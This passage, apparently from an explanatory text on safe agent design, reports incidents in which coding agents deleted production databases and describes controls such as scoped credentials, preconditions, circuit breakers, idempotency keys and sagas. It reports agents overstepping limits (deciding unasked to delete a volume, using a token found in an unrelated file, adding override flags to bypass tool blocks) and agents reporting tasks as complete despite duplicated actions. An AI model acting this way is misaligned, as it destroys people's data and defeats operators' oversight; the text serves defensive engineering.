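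The agent was doing a routine task in *staging*, a separate environment for trying out changes. When it hit a credential mismatch, it decided without asking to fix the problem by deleting a volume, the virtual disk that holds a database. It then searched for an API token, which works like a password for programs, and found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created this token to add and remove web domains. The agent used the token to delete the production volume in a single request, which Crane says took nine seconds.

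Crane wrote that every Railway token is effectively all-powerful. According to Abdelwahab, PocketOS's token covered the whole account, but Railway also offered tokens for a single workspace, project or environment, a choice its set-up page did not make obvious. A token restricted to staging would have protected production. These narrower tokens limit where a program can act, but Crane also wanted limits on which operations it can perform.

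They also differ on the backups. Crane said that Railway kept them in the same volume, so they disappeared with it, and that the newest copy he could restore was three months old. Abdelwahab said that the deletion had made the backups look unavailable, and that Railway also keeps disaster copies at another site. For more than 30 hours, Railway could not tell Crane whether recovery was possible. Meanwhile, he helped customers reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Leib (2026) reported in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* that, by 30 April, both sides said the data was back.

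| What happened | Control that would have stopped it or reduced the harm |
| --- | --- |
| The agent chose deletion to fix a credential problem | A list of permitted actions that leaves out deletion |
| It found a token in an unrelated file | Short-lived tokens that nobody stores on disk, and a sandbox that limits which files the agent can read |
| The token worked for deletion and in production | Credentials limited by operation and environment |
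| Railway carried out the request immediately | A check of the volume's current use, outside confirmation, or delayed deletion |
| The visible backups disappeared too | Backups that the agent's credentials cannot delete |
| Nobody knew whether recovery was possible | A restore procedure that staff have rehearsed |

Many reports relied on the agent's written "confession", in which it listed the rules it had broken. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database"* advised caution about details that came from the chatbot. A model asked afterwards to explain an action writes a plausible explanation from the text in its context, and that explanation may not give the real cause.

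### Why an instruction in the prompt is not a limit

PocketOS had given the agent safety rules, including one that, as the agent quoted it, prohibited destructive commands in git (a program that tracks versions of code) unless the user asked for them. The agent deleted the volume with a web request rather than a git command, so the model would have had to infer that the rule applied.

A rule given to the model as text, however well worded, makes violations less likely but can't rule them out, because no program checks the model's output against the rule before the harness runs it. Suppose a model obeys an instruction 99.9% of the time when breaking it would help with the task. Over 1,000 such occasions, the chance of at least one violation is about 63% ($1 - 0.999^{1000}$).

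If the credential can't delete anything, the chance of a deletion through that credential is zero, however the model behaves.

Warnings in tools have the same weakness. When a database tool blocks a dangerous command, its error message often names the option that overrides the block, and an agent trying to finish without an error may add that option (Madden, 2026, *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*). Madden works for Prisma, which sells a safer tool, but anyone can verify this by reading the error messages.

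Training also changes how likely a model is to make a harmful decision, but it doesn't limit the damage such a decision can do. OpenAI used extra cautionary prompts to stop earlier models overwriting users' data. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the company trained this caution into GPT-5.6 instead. Its largest version, Sol, scored slightly below GPT-5.5 at avoiding overwrites. In coding tests, the GPT-5.6 models also went beyond the user's intent more often than GPT-5.5, though they still did so rarely.

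An enforced rule runs in code that receives the call and can refuse it, such as the harness, the tool's server or the database's permission system. In the cold store example, the courier could issue a key that works only for the clinic's own bookings, which would be safer than writing "never cancel another clinic's van" in the coordinator's instructions.

### Mistaking production for a test database

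Separate credentials matter most when test and production systems look alike. In July 2026, two coding agents erased live databases they treated as disposable.

The first, GPT-5.6 Sol, was supposed to generate sample data for local testing. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1672* (2026), the model ran the project's tests and then a clean-up that emptied the live user table, because the address configured for the test database pointed to production. Somebody else had introduced this silent fault.

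In the second case, Claude Opus 5 supplied the wrong address itself. A developer had connected it to a personal website's live database and allowed it to fix problems on its own. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) describes how the agent ran a Prisma command that compares two database designs. The command first erases a scratch "shadow database" and then uses it for the comparison, but the agent had named the live database as the shadow. All 22 tables lost their contents, including users, reviews and almost 130 entries about software tools. Two of the tables disappeared because they were missing from the outdated project files that Prisma used to rebuild the database. The agent then stopped, immediately told the developer about the loss and said it was at fault. *Incident 1676* (AI Incident Database, 2026) records that the developer later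 recovered or rebuilt most of the content.

People make this mistake too. In the Railway forum post *Production database dropped by shadow-database-url mistake*, azarapersi reported running the same command with the same wrong address. So much of the blame lies with the tool, but an agent with broad access can make the mistake within minutes and with nobody watching.

A rule that allowed "harmless" commands by name would have let this command through, because it normally only plans a change. A database account without permission to erase tables would have stopped both agents. OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux, quoted in Willison (2026), similarly said that most of the file deletions in a separate set of reports happened when users gave the agent full access without a sandbox or automatic review.

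These cases don't show how often agents destroy data. Crane lists earlier incidents involving Cursor, and Madden lists several involving other tools, but neither reports how many runs ended without harm. People are also much more likely to post about a wiped database than about a run without problems.

### Checking the live system before a change

A *precondition* is a statement that must be true before a change goes ahead. The program that makes the change checks the statement against the live system, rather than relying on the coordinator's account of it. Railway could have required the agent to name the volume's environment in its delete request. If the agent had written "staging", the request would have failed, because the volume belonged to production.

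Madden describes how Prisma 8 uses preconditions for changes to a database's structure:

1. The database stores a marker with the version of its current design.
2. Each planned change states which version it starts from. If the marker doesn't match, the program refuses before it changes anything.
3. Each operation first runs a query to confirm that, for example, the new column does not exist yet.
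4. After the operation, a second query confirms that the column now exists. If it doesn't, the program undoes the change.

Madden expects this to catch wrong database addresses. It will when the databases have different versions, but a test database and a production database at the same version would both pass. The production database therefore also needs a label that identifies it as production.

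In the cold store, `update_batch` could reject a change of B-204's status to "awaiting transfer" unless the courier's system confirms the booking. That would prevent a false record when the coordinator updates the database before booking a van and none is available.

A *dry run* calculates the effects of a change without carrying it out. Prisma 8's update command lists the operations that would destroy data and stops if no person is present. A flag permits only the listed operations, whereas older flags permitted any data loss. Prisma also plans a service that first tries each change on a copy of the production database. As the July case shows, developers need to confirm that the dry run changes nothing.

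Some protections only delay the change. Railway's dashboard held deleted volumes for 48 hours, but the older API that the agent used did not. Railway has since added the delay to that API. Crane also wants deletions to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete. Typing the volume's name would not be enough, because an agent can type it, and an email confirmation fails if the agent can read the mailbox.

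### Caps and circuit breakers

Some actions are harmless once but expensive when repeated. Suppose each van costs $c$, the courier accepts at most $r$ bookings an hour, somebody notices the problem after $T$ hours, and no more than $N$ bookings are allowed in that time. The loss is then at most

$$c \times \min(N,\ rT).$$

If each van costs \$150 and the limit is two an hour, a coordinator stuck in a loop could spend \$2,400 in the eight hours before the pharmacist wakes up. A cap of three vans a night reduces this to \$450. A cap on the number of actions would not have helped PocketOS, because a single deletion caused the damage.

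A *circuit breaker* is code between the coordinator and a tool that can cut off the coordinator's access to that tool. Normally it passes calls on and counts failures. When the count reaches a threshold, it rejects every call. After a waiting period, it lets one test call through and restores access if that call succeeds.

A coordinator's most harmful calls often go through without an error, so the circuit breaker should count successful calls as well as failed ones, for example by tripping at the third van booked in a day. If the clinic needs a van every other day on average, and each need arises independently, this breaker would trip needlessly on about 1.4% of days, or five times a year. That is acceptable if the breaker then phones the pharmacist, who can approve the booking. A person should also reset the breaker, because an automatic reset would rely on a test call, which would book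 a real van.

Cutting off the coordinator does not cool the room, so the clinic would still need a simple backup, such as the separately controlled cooling unit in the Simplex example.

### Backups the agent cannot reach

A backup protects against an agent's wrong decision only if the agent can't delete the backup too. The backup needs its own credentials, which the agent never receives, and a period during which nobody can delete it. Storing it on a different disk is not enough if one token controls both disks.

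Backup copies also differ in what they protect against. In a forum thread titled *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a Railway customer who had erased data inside a database asked for the same recovery as PocketOS. The customer was told that these were "two very different scenarios", because the snapshot used to restore PocketOS's data covered the deletion of a whole volume.

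The time between copies matters as well. If an agent destroys data at a random moment, restoring a daily backup loses 12 hours of work on average. Restoring PocketOS's old copy lost three months. Railway also offers point-in-time recovery, which continuously saves the database's log of changes to a separate storage area. Operators can restore the state just before the mistake if somebody notices it while the log still covers that moment.

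### The AWS outage linked to Kiro

It can be hard to tell whether an agent's choice or its permissions caused an incident. In December 2025, Amazon's cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), had an outage in Cost Explorer, a tool customers use to track their spending. According to a Financial Times report summarised by Reuters, the outage lasted 13 hours and began after engineers let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes. Kiro had reportedly decided to "delete and recreate the environment".

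Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". The company said that the outage affected one service in one of 39 regions and that no customer contacted it about the interruption. It argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action. The Financial Times' *An AI coding bot took down Amazon Web Services* (2026) had also cited three employees who said that another of the company's tools, Amazon Q Developer, was involved in an earlier outage. Amazon called the newspaper's claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false".

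The two explanations of the December outage are compatible. Kiro may have chosen a destructive action, as the newspaper reported, and the engineer's role may have had broader permissions than expected, as Amazon said. Which of these to call the fault is partly a matter of judgement. Amazon later made peer review mandatory for access to production, which suggests that it considered its existing permission controls too weak for people as well as agents.

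A similar dispute followed in March 2026 over outages in Amazon's shopping business. A briefing note described a "trend of incidents" and listed AI-assisted changes among the factors, according to Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that somebody deleted the reference to AI before the meeting. Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI and that AI did not cause it.

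### What a human approver sees

*What really caused that AWS outage in December?* (2026) reports that AWS said Kiro asks for authorisation before every action by default, and that the engineer had misunderstood their own privileges. AWS would not reveal what Kiro asked or what the engineer answered. The wording of the request matters because an engineer could approve the same action in response to "May I delete this environment and build it again?" or the vaguer "Shall I clean up this environment?"

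Code should therefore generate the approval request from the actual tool call. In the cold store, the pharmacist should receive the batch number, the number of doses, the destination, the fee and the current temperatures, read directly from the thermometers. If the coordinator writes the request, the request will contain the coordinator's error, and the pharmacist will probably approve "repair under way, no van needed".

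Code should also decide when to ask for confirmation. OpenAI trains GPT-5.6 to follow a confirmation policy when it operates a computer, and supplies that policy in the system message. This lets developers adjust the policy quickly, but the model still has to identify which actions need confirmation.

Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, accept 93% of permission requests. In a February study, *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice*, the company found that new users let the agent run without individual approvals in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching the agent and interrupting it.

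A 93% approval rate does not prove that people are careless. If only one request in 500 is harmful, a reviewer who approves everything is right 99.8% of the time. The useful figure is the share of harmful requests that reviewers reject, which can't be calculated from permission logs alone. An organisation could measure it by occasionally inserting a harmless test request that a careful reviewer should refuse.

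As with alarms, requesting approval less often probably helps. If the cold-store coordinator requested approval only before moving vaccine to an unfamiliar address, the requests would be rare enough to get the pharmacist's attention.

Rare requests create a different problem, because people lose skills that they seldom use. *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk After Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) followed experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. Before the introduction, doctors found at least one growth in 28.4% of examinations. Afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of the examinations they did without AI. The study was observational, so other changes may explain part of the drop, and reading images differs from repairing an outage. Still, a pharmacist who hasn't arranged a transfer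 by hand for a year may struggle when the coordinator fails. Regular drills without the coordinator would help staff keep these skills.

### Official guidance in 2026

Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, published in January 2026, advises organisations to choose suitable uses and to limit an agent's autonomy and its access to tools and data before deployment. It also advises them to keep people accountable and to define the points at which an agent needs approval. The framework also covers user training and technical controls throughout an agent's life, such as testing and lists of permitted services.

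Later that spring, cybersecurity agencies from Australia, the United States and partner countries published *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*. They advise organisations to start with low-risk tasks and avoid giving agents broad access. They also advise organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, and to put reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency.

Both documents recommend controls that would have protected PocketOS. Neither sets numbers, such as how long a token may last or how many approvals one person can review in a day, so operators have to work these out from their own logs.

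### Agents as first responders

The strongest case for giving agents more freedom comes from outages, when a fast response matters. Software companies keep engineers *on call* to respond to alarms at any hour. In *On-Call Is Now Theatre*, Tane (2026) argues that agents should respond first. Human attention is scarce, so companies set alarms to ignore weak signals, such as a queue that is slightly longer than usual. Agents could investigate thousands of these signals, fix what they can, and collect evidence on the rest, waking an engineer only for new problems. Tane is building a company that sells this kind of product.

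Companies already use agents for parts of this work. In Anthropic's *Claude on call*, an engineer describes a night when about 44 tests on a new service had stopped running, and Claude traced the problem to a setting someone had switched on that morning. Google's *AI in SRE* describes agents for complex on-call duties, along with governance rules for high-stakes systems.

Lorin Hochstein, who writes about software reliability, expects agents to resolve many outages. In *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (Hochstein, 2026), he warns of an outage that is too complex for the agents, which try to repair it anyway and make it worse. Engineers who join late then have to understand both the original problem and everything the agents changed, perhaps while the agents are still making changes. He doubts that better models will solve this, because more capable agents may be harder to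 predict.

A smaller incident followed this pattern in March 2026, when an agent running Claude Code mistakenly created duplicate resources for the course platform DataTalks.Club, then deleted the platform's production database while trying to remove them, according to TechRepublic's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*. AWS restored the data within about a day. A DevOps engineer quoted in TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) warns that agents can compound a first mistake with further actions. Claude Opus 5 did stop and report the damage in July, but one such case is weak grounds for relying on agents to do so.

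Average repair times can hide the danger. Suppose engineers take 40 minutes per outage, and agents fix 90% of outages in 5 minutes. The average then stays below 40 minutes as long as the remaining 10% take less than 355 minutes each:

$$0.9 \times 5 + 0.1 \times 355 = 40.$$

A company could report faster repairs on average while its worst outages last almost six hours instead of 40 minutes. For a hospital or a cold store, the longest outage may matter more than the average.

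Tane and Hochstein disagree mainly about whether an agent will recognise that a problem is beyond it. In the ITBench trajectories, failing to recognise when to stop was one of the errors most closely tied to failure, which supports Hochstein's concern. A limit in code makes the agent's own judgement less important. The agent could be allowed to read everything but make only a few kinds of reversible repair, such as restarting a service. After two failed repairs, its write access would expire and the harness would call an engineer and provide a list of every change the agent had made.

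Tane suggests an even safer first step. For two weeks, the agent has read access and posts its diagnosis of one noisy alert, while engineers count how often they find something it missed. This tests diagnosis but not what the agent does after a failed repair. Fault injection on a copy of the system could test that before the agent gets any write access.

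## Retries, conflicting updates and undoing actions

An engineer who takes over from an agent needs a list of what the agent has changed. That list can be wrong even if the harness recorded every reply, because a request can take effect without returning a reply.

### Two vans for one batch

In the cold store's normal run, the coordinator books one van for batch B-204 and receives the number C-57. Suppose that the connection drops at the wrong moment:

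1. The coordinator requests a van for B-204 to "District Hospital", with pick-up at 06:45.
2. The courier's system stores booking C-57 and replies, but the reply gets lost.
3. After 30 seconds the harness stops waiting and adds a timeout error to the prompt.
4. The coordinator treats the timeout as a failure and writes a new request, this time to "District Hosp., loading bay" at 06:50.
5. The courier's system has no booking with these details, so it stores a second one, C-58, and confirms it.
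6. The coordinator reports C-58 to the pharmacist. Two vans come, and the clinic pays for both.

The coordinator makes its error at step 4. After a timeout, the courier may never have received the request, may have completed it, or may still be working on it.

Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, measured how often agents duplicate an action in each situation. The study ran nine models through 25,930 tasks in a simulation of six services, such as billing and email, and recorded every effect. These are the results for the six strongest models, which include GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5:

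| What happened to the request | Runs with a duplicate |
| --- | --- |
| It took effect, but the reply got lost | 0.5% |
| It took effect, but the service returned a server error | 8% |
| It was still in progress and took effect 90 seconds later | 56% |
| The network delivered it twice | 74% |

Strong models usually check whether an action succeeded before retrying it, so most would avoid the mistake in the example. The instructions also helped by specifying that every action should happen exactly once. When Li removed that sentence for six models, duplicates rose from 12% to 22% in cases that a check could have resolved. Ordinary software can also bypass the models' checks. When a software layer automatically resent failed requests before the model received any error, the share of runs without duplicates or omissions fell from 72% to 50%.

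In 90% of the runs with a duplicate, the agent reported the task as completed.

### Why checking first can fail

Li also proves that checking alone can't solve the problem. Suppose the courier either never received the request or will process it after a long delay. In both cases the coordinator gets a timeout and then finds no booking. To guarantee that a van is booked within $T$ minutes in the first case, it must send a second request by then. It has observed the same things in the second case, so it sends a second request there too. If the delay is longer than $T$ plus the time $\lambda$ that a new booking takes to appear in the courier's list, the clinic gets two vans.

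A guaranteed maximum processing time $\Delta$ would help, since the coordinator could wait $\Delta + \lambda$ before checking. With a fixed delay of 90 seconds, a harness with an assumed maximum of two minutes succeeded in 99% of runs. When the delay varied between 40 seconds and two hours, a harness with an assumed maximum of one hour succeeded in only 84%, and the average task took 50 minutes, which is probably too long when a room is at 7.4 °C.

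Being able to check whether an action has already happened can even make models more likely to duplicate it. The strongest models duplicated about 30% of the actions they could look up but not safely repeat, compared with 13% of those they couldn't look up. Without a lookup, they usually asked a human operator.

### Idempotency keys

An operation is *idempotent* if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. Setting B-204's status to "awaiting transfer" is idempotent, but booking a van is not. An *idempotency key* makes it safe to retry a request like the van booking. The client attaches a unique code to the request, and the server stores the code with the result. If the same code arrives again, the server returns the stored result instead of repeating the operation. This works even while the original request is still in progress.

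When Li let every action accept a key, agents attached one in 98% of runs, and duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. Agents retried delayed requests with the original key 432 times, and none of these retries caused a duplicate. The remaining duplicates came from agents that sent the first request without a key or changed the key for the retry, for example by adding "-retry1".

Wang and colleagues warn that a key computed from the request's text may not match if the model rewords the request when retrying. If the model generates the key itself, it may generate a different one for the retry. Reusing the original key with a reworded request also fails, because services such as the payment company Stripe reject a reused key if the request's details have changed.

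Small changes in a prompt can affect which key a model chooses. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) gave GPT-5.6 Luna a valid key and an unrelated, invalid one. Luna reused the valid key in 39 of 40 decisions when the prompt labelled the invalid key "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when the label was "Candidate recovery key". GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra chose correctly every time. All three models ran without extended reasoning.

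The service must also support keys. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested two small Llama models on 12 business tasks in which the reply to a completed action got lost. Attaching keys reduced the share of trials with duplicates only from 53% to 45%, because just three of the 12 services recognised them.

### Storing the intention before sending

The harness can manage keys more reliably than the model. In the cold store, it could book a van like this:

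1. Before sending anything, the harness saves the purpose ("move B-204 out of the cold room"), the exact request, a random key and the status "unconfirmed".
2. It sends the saved request with the key.
3. If the courier confirms, the harness saves the booking number.
4. If the request times out, the harness blocks any other booking for the same purpose and looks up the key in the courier's system. The clinic's courier would have to add a tool for this.
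5. If the booking exists, the harness passes its number to the coordinator. If not, it resends the saved request word for word with the same key.
6. If the courier doesn't support keys and can't confirm that the first request has ended without a booking, the harness calls the pharmacist.

If the harness crashes halfway, the saved record still shows that a booking may exist. The pharmacist should be able to open a new record for the same purpose, since the clinic will need a second van if the first breaks down.

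The last two steps follow a rule from Liu and colleagues. A retry is justified if a valid key protects it, or if the original request has definitely ended without effect. This table shows how many vans come under different policies:

| Response to the timeout | Request never arrived | Request still in progress | Van booked, reply lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Resend with the original key | 1 | 1 | 1 |
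| Write a new request | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Check an up-to-date list, then write a new request if it shows no booking | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Keys also expire. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists what a service should state in advance, including how long it remembers a key and how late an old request can still take effect. The recovery program can be simple. In 37 simulated cases, a planner that searched several steps ahead safely completed 28, and three simpler programs each safely completed 28 as well.

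### Two agents and one stock record

Keys prevent one action from taking effect twice, but they don't help when two agents make different updates to the same dose count. Suppose the clinic also has agents that allocate vaccine. Both read that B-204 has 1,200 doses. One allocates 200 to a school and writes 1,000. The other then allocates 300 to a care home and writes 900. Only 700 doses are free, but the database now shows 900.

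In a *race*, the result depends on the timing of the agents' steps. *S-Bus* (2026) had four agents write to one shared entry with no protection, and they silently overwrote one another's work in all 20 trials.

A *version check* prevents this. The database gives each record a version number and accepts a change only if the number has not changed since the agent read the record. The care-home agent's write would fail because the school allocation had changed the version number from 7 to 8, and the agent would have to read the record again. A *lock* instead makes the second agent wait to read the record until the first has finished.

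Agents can conflict even when each has its own records to write. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a race between two agents on a live computer cluster. Agent A listed the services that were running a faulty version and started repairing them. Agent B made a trial copy of one of these services before agent A had repaired it, so the copy had the same fault. Agent A then repaired everything on its list, which didn't include the copy. It saw the copy in its final check but judged it to be outside its task. Both agents reported success, and the faulty copy stayed ready for use. If either agent had finished before the other began, the copy would have had the correct version.

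### Minutes between reading and writing

Version checks and locks work well in databases because a program usually holds a record for only milliseconds. A model may think for minutes. If other changes to a record arrive at random at an average rate of $r$ per minute, the chance that a version check fails after $t$ minutes is

$$1 - e^{-rt}.$$

If other agents change a record once every ten minutes on average, a program that takes 10 milliseconds between reading the record and writing to it fails about once in 60,000 attempts. A model that takes three minutes fails 26% of the time, and one that takes ten minutes fails 63% of the time. Each failure may waste all the work done since the read. Locking the record avoids that waste but makes every other agent that needs it wait. Two agents can also deadlock, blocking each other permanently because each has locked a record the other needs.

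Lyu and colleagues compared these methods on ten tasks in which agents competed for the same data. Speed and token use are relative to running the agents one after another.

| Method | Speed | Tokens | Problem per trial |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Locks | 1.04× | not stated | 0.81 deadlocks |
| Version checks with a full restart | 0.93× | 1.83× | 0.95 restarts |
| CoAgent | 1.4× | 1.15× | correctness within 5% of running one at a time |

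Without coordination, only 13% of trials ended correctly. CoAgent fixes the agents' order in advance and lets them work at the same time. When a change affects something an agent has read, the software notifies the agent, which decides whether the change matters and, if so, redoes only the steps that depended on it. The software reverses changes that happened in the wrong order. The guarantee of a correct result depends on the model's judgment, and a cheap model misjudged a notification in 5% of trials.

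For simple records, the tool can do the check and the update in a single operation. If the stock database offered an operation to "allocate 300 doses if at least 300 are free", it would need to lock the record only during that operation, however long the agent took to decide.

Agents that only read can still spread outdated information. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) describes an agent that read a ticket and passed on its assessment just before another agent changed the ticket. A version check that runs when an agent writes data missed this because the first agent never wrote anything.

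### Why one transaction rarely covers every system

Within one database, a *transaction* groups several changes so that either all of them take effect or none do. Two-phase commit can extend this to several systems. A controlling program asks each system to prepare its change and promise that it can complete the change. If they all promise, the program tells them to commit. Otherwise, they all cancel.

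Between the promise and the final decision, each system has to keep its part reserved. The courier would have to hold a van for as long as the clinic's model was running, and longer if the clinic's harness crashed. Few companies would let a customer's software block their records like this. The hospital, the repair company and the courier would also have to support the same procedure. In *SagaLLM*, Chang and Geng (2025) also reject two-phase commit for agents because of its overhead and the risk of blocking.

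### Sagas and compensating actions

Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed an alternative in 1987, which they called a *saga*. It divides a long task into steps $T_1, \dots, T_n$ that take effect immediately. Each step has a *compensating action* $C_i$, a new action that offsets its effect. If step $T_j$ fails, the system runs

$$T_1, T_2, \dots, T_{j-1}, C_{j-1}, \dots, C_2, C_1.$$

Suppose the coordinator books a van and sets the batch to "awaiting transfer", but the hospital's refrigerator turns out to be full. The saga changes the batch's status back and then cancels the van. It undoes the steps in reverse order because later steps may depend on earlier ones.

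A saga gives weaker protection than a transaction. Other agents can read the status "awaiting transfer" and act on it before the saga reverses it. The courier may keep a cancellation fee. The cancellation can also time out, so it needs its own key and saved record. A compensating action should offset only the change it is undoing. If the saga cancelled an allocation of 300 doses by restoring the old total, it would erase any allocation another agent had made since, so it should add 300 doses back instead.

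Chang and Geng's SagaLLM adapts sagas for LLM agents. It stores completed actions, dependencies and compensating actions outside the model's context, and separate agents with small contexts check each plan. In the travel-booking example, when a flight booking fails, the system cancels the related hotel and train bookings.

The SagaLLM paper tested its system on four scheduling problems with models from early 2025. In one, friends had to collect people and parcels before a wedding when a traffic accident disrupted the plan at 13:00. DeepSeek R1 sent a driver to the airport at 13:05, although he had already arrived there at 12:40. SagaLLM's permanent record of completed actions is meant to prevent such mistakes. The paper states that only SagaLLM handled the accident correctly, but its own results show that OpenAI's o1 also got everyone there on time. The paper gives no success rates, and the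 tests changed schedules without cancelling any real bookings. The tests therefore support keeping a record of past actions more than they support automatic compensation.

*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) criticises SagaLLM for relying on an LLM to find the right compensating action and its inputs. A model that booked the wrong van could also cancel the wrong booking. In CoAgent, each tool instead registers its reverse action before making a change, so ordinary code can undo the change.

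### Putting irreversible actions last

Sah and colleagues sort actions by whether anyone can undo them. In the cold store, the classes might look like this:

| Action | Class | What can undo or offset it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Change a batch's status | Reversible | Restore the earlier status |
| Book a van | Compensable | Cancel it, perhaps for a fee |
| Open a repair ticket | Compensable | Withdraw it, although the engineer may have left |
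| Send a message | Irreversible | Nothing, though a correction may help |
| Destroy warm vaccine | Irreversible | Nothing |

A coordinator should normally take reversible actions first, then compensable ones, and leave irreversible ones until everything else has succeeded. Suppose a task has one irreversible step and two others that each fail independently 5% of the time. Taking the irreversible step first means that 9.75% of runs ($1 - 0.95^2$) end with a permanent effect from a failed task, compared with none if it is taken last.

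The order of actions must also keep the records accurate, so B-204's status before the booking should be "arranging transfer", not "awaiting transfer". Urgency can justify a different order. With the room at 7.4 °C, the coordinator should probably book the van before the hospital confirms that it has space, because a cancellation fee would cost much less than losing 1,200 doses.

Code should enforce the order, because models don't seem to take more care with irreversible actions. After an unclear error, the agents in Li's study repeated irreversible actions without checking in 9.6% of cases and reversible ones in 6.3%, a difference that could be due to chance.

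*Cordon* (2026) describes a system that holds back every outside effect until it has checked the whole task. This works for a message to the pharmacist, but not for a booking whose number the coordinator needs for its next step.

### Restoring an agent can repeat a payment

Many agent frameworks save *checkpoints*, copies of the agent's state that they can restore after a crash. Restoring a checkpoint would have been enough to recover just over a third of the failed runs that Wang and colleagues traced. But it can cause new harm, because the restored state may lack a payment that the bank still has on record.

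Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Safe to Resume?*, demonstrated this with the framework LangGraph:

1. A user approves an invoice, and LangGraph saves a checkpoint.
2. The agent pays the invoice and requests a receipt from a server that an attacker controls.
3. The server returns an error, so the step never finishes and LangGraph saves no new checkpoint.
4. LangGraph resumes from the old checkpoint, in which the invoice is approved but unpaid, and the agent pays again.

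An ordinary network fault at step 3 could have the same result.

A bank that rejects repeated reference numbers may still accept a duplicate payment. In *ACRFence*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested such a bank in simulation, using Claude Code running Qwen3-32B. After a restore, the model generated a new reference number, so the bank accepted the repeated transfer as new. The payment went through twice in all ten runs with a restore and in none of the ten without one.

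Changing when the framework saves its progress doesn't solve the problem. Wu and colleagues interrupted 96 simulated workflows between an outside action and the saving of its record. Recovery failed in 90 cases when the agent acted first, typically because it repeated the action, and in 93 when it saved first, typically because it skipped an action that had never happened. They placed every interruption at the worst point, so these figures don't measure how often the problem occurs in practice. In 2.3% of 1,735 benchmark runs, the restored agent had no record of outside effects that had already occurred, but few of those tasks acted on outside services.

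A restore can also give an agent back a permission it has already used. In a second test by Zheng and colleagues, an agent used a manager's one-time approval to delete a customer's data. After a restore, the agent had the approval again and tried to use it to delete another customer's data. The second deletion succeeded in both attempts when the server checked only that the approval was genuine, and in none when the server kept a list of used approvals.

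Wu and colleagues recommend idempotency guarantees, lasting records of external effects, and transactions where services support them. In the cold store, the harness should keep its saved intentions outside the checkpoint. If the coordinator were restored to its 06:00 state, it would then find that its van might already be booked, and the harness could look up the original key before the model wrote another request.

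Zheng and colleagues propose a tool, also called ACRFence, that logs every irreversible call. After a restore, a small LLM compares each new call with the logged ones. If the purpose is the same, the tool returns the old result without acting again. If it differs, the tool blocks the call until someone explicitly starts a new branch of the task. The researchers have not yet built the tool, and the LLM could make mistakes. If it treated a request for another batch's van as a repeat of the original booking, the tool would return C-57's confirmation and no second van would come.
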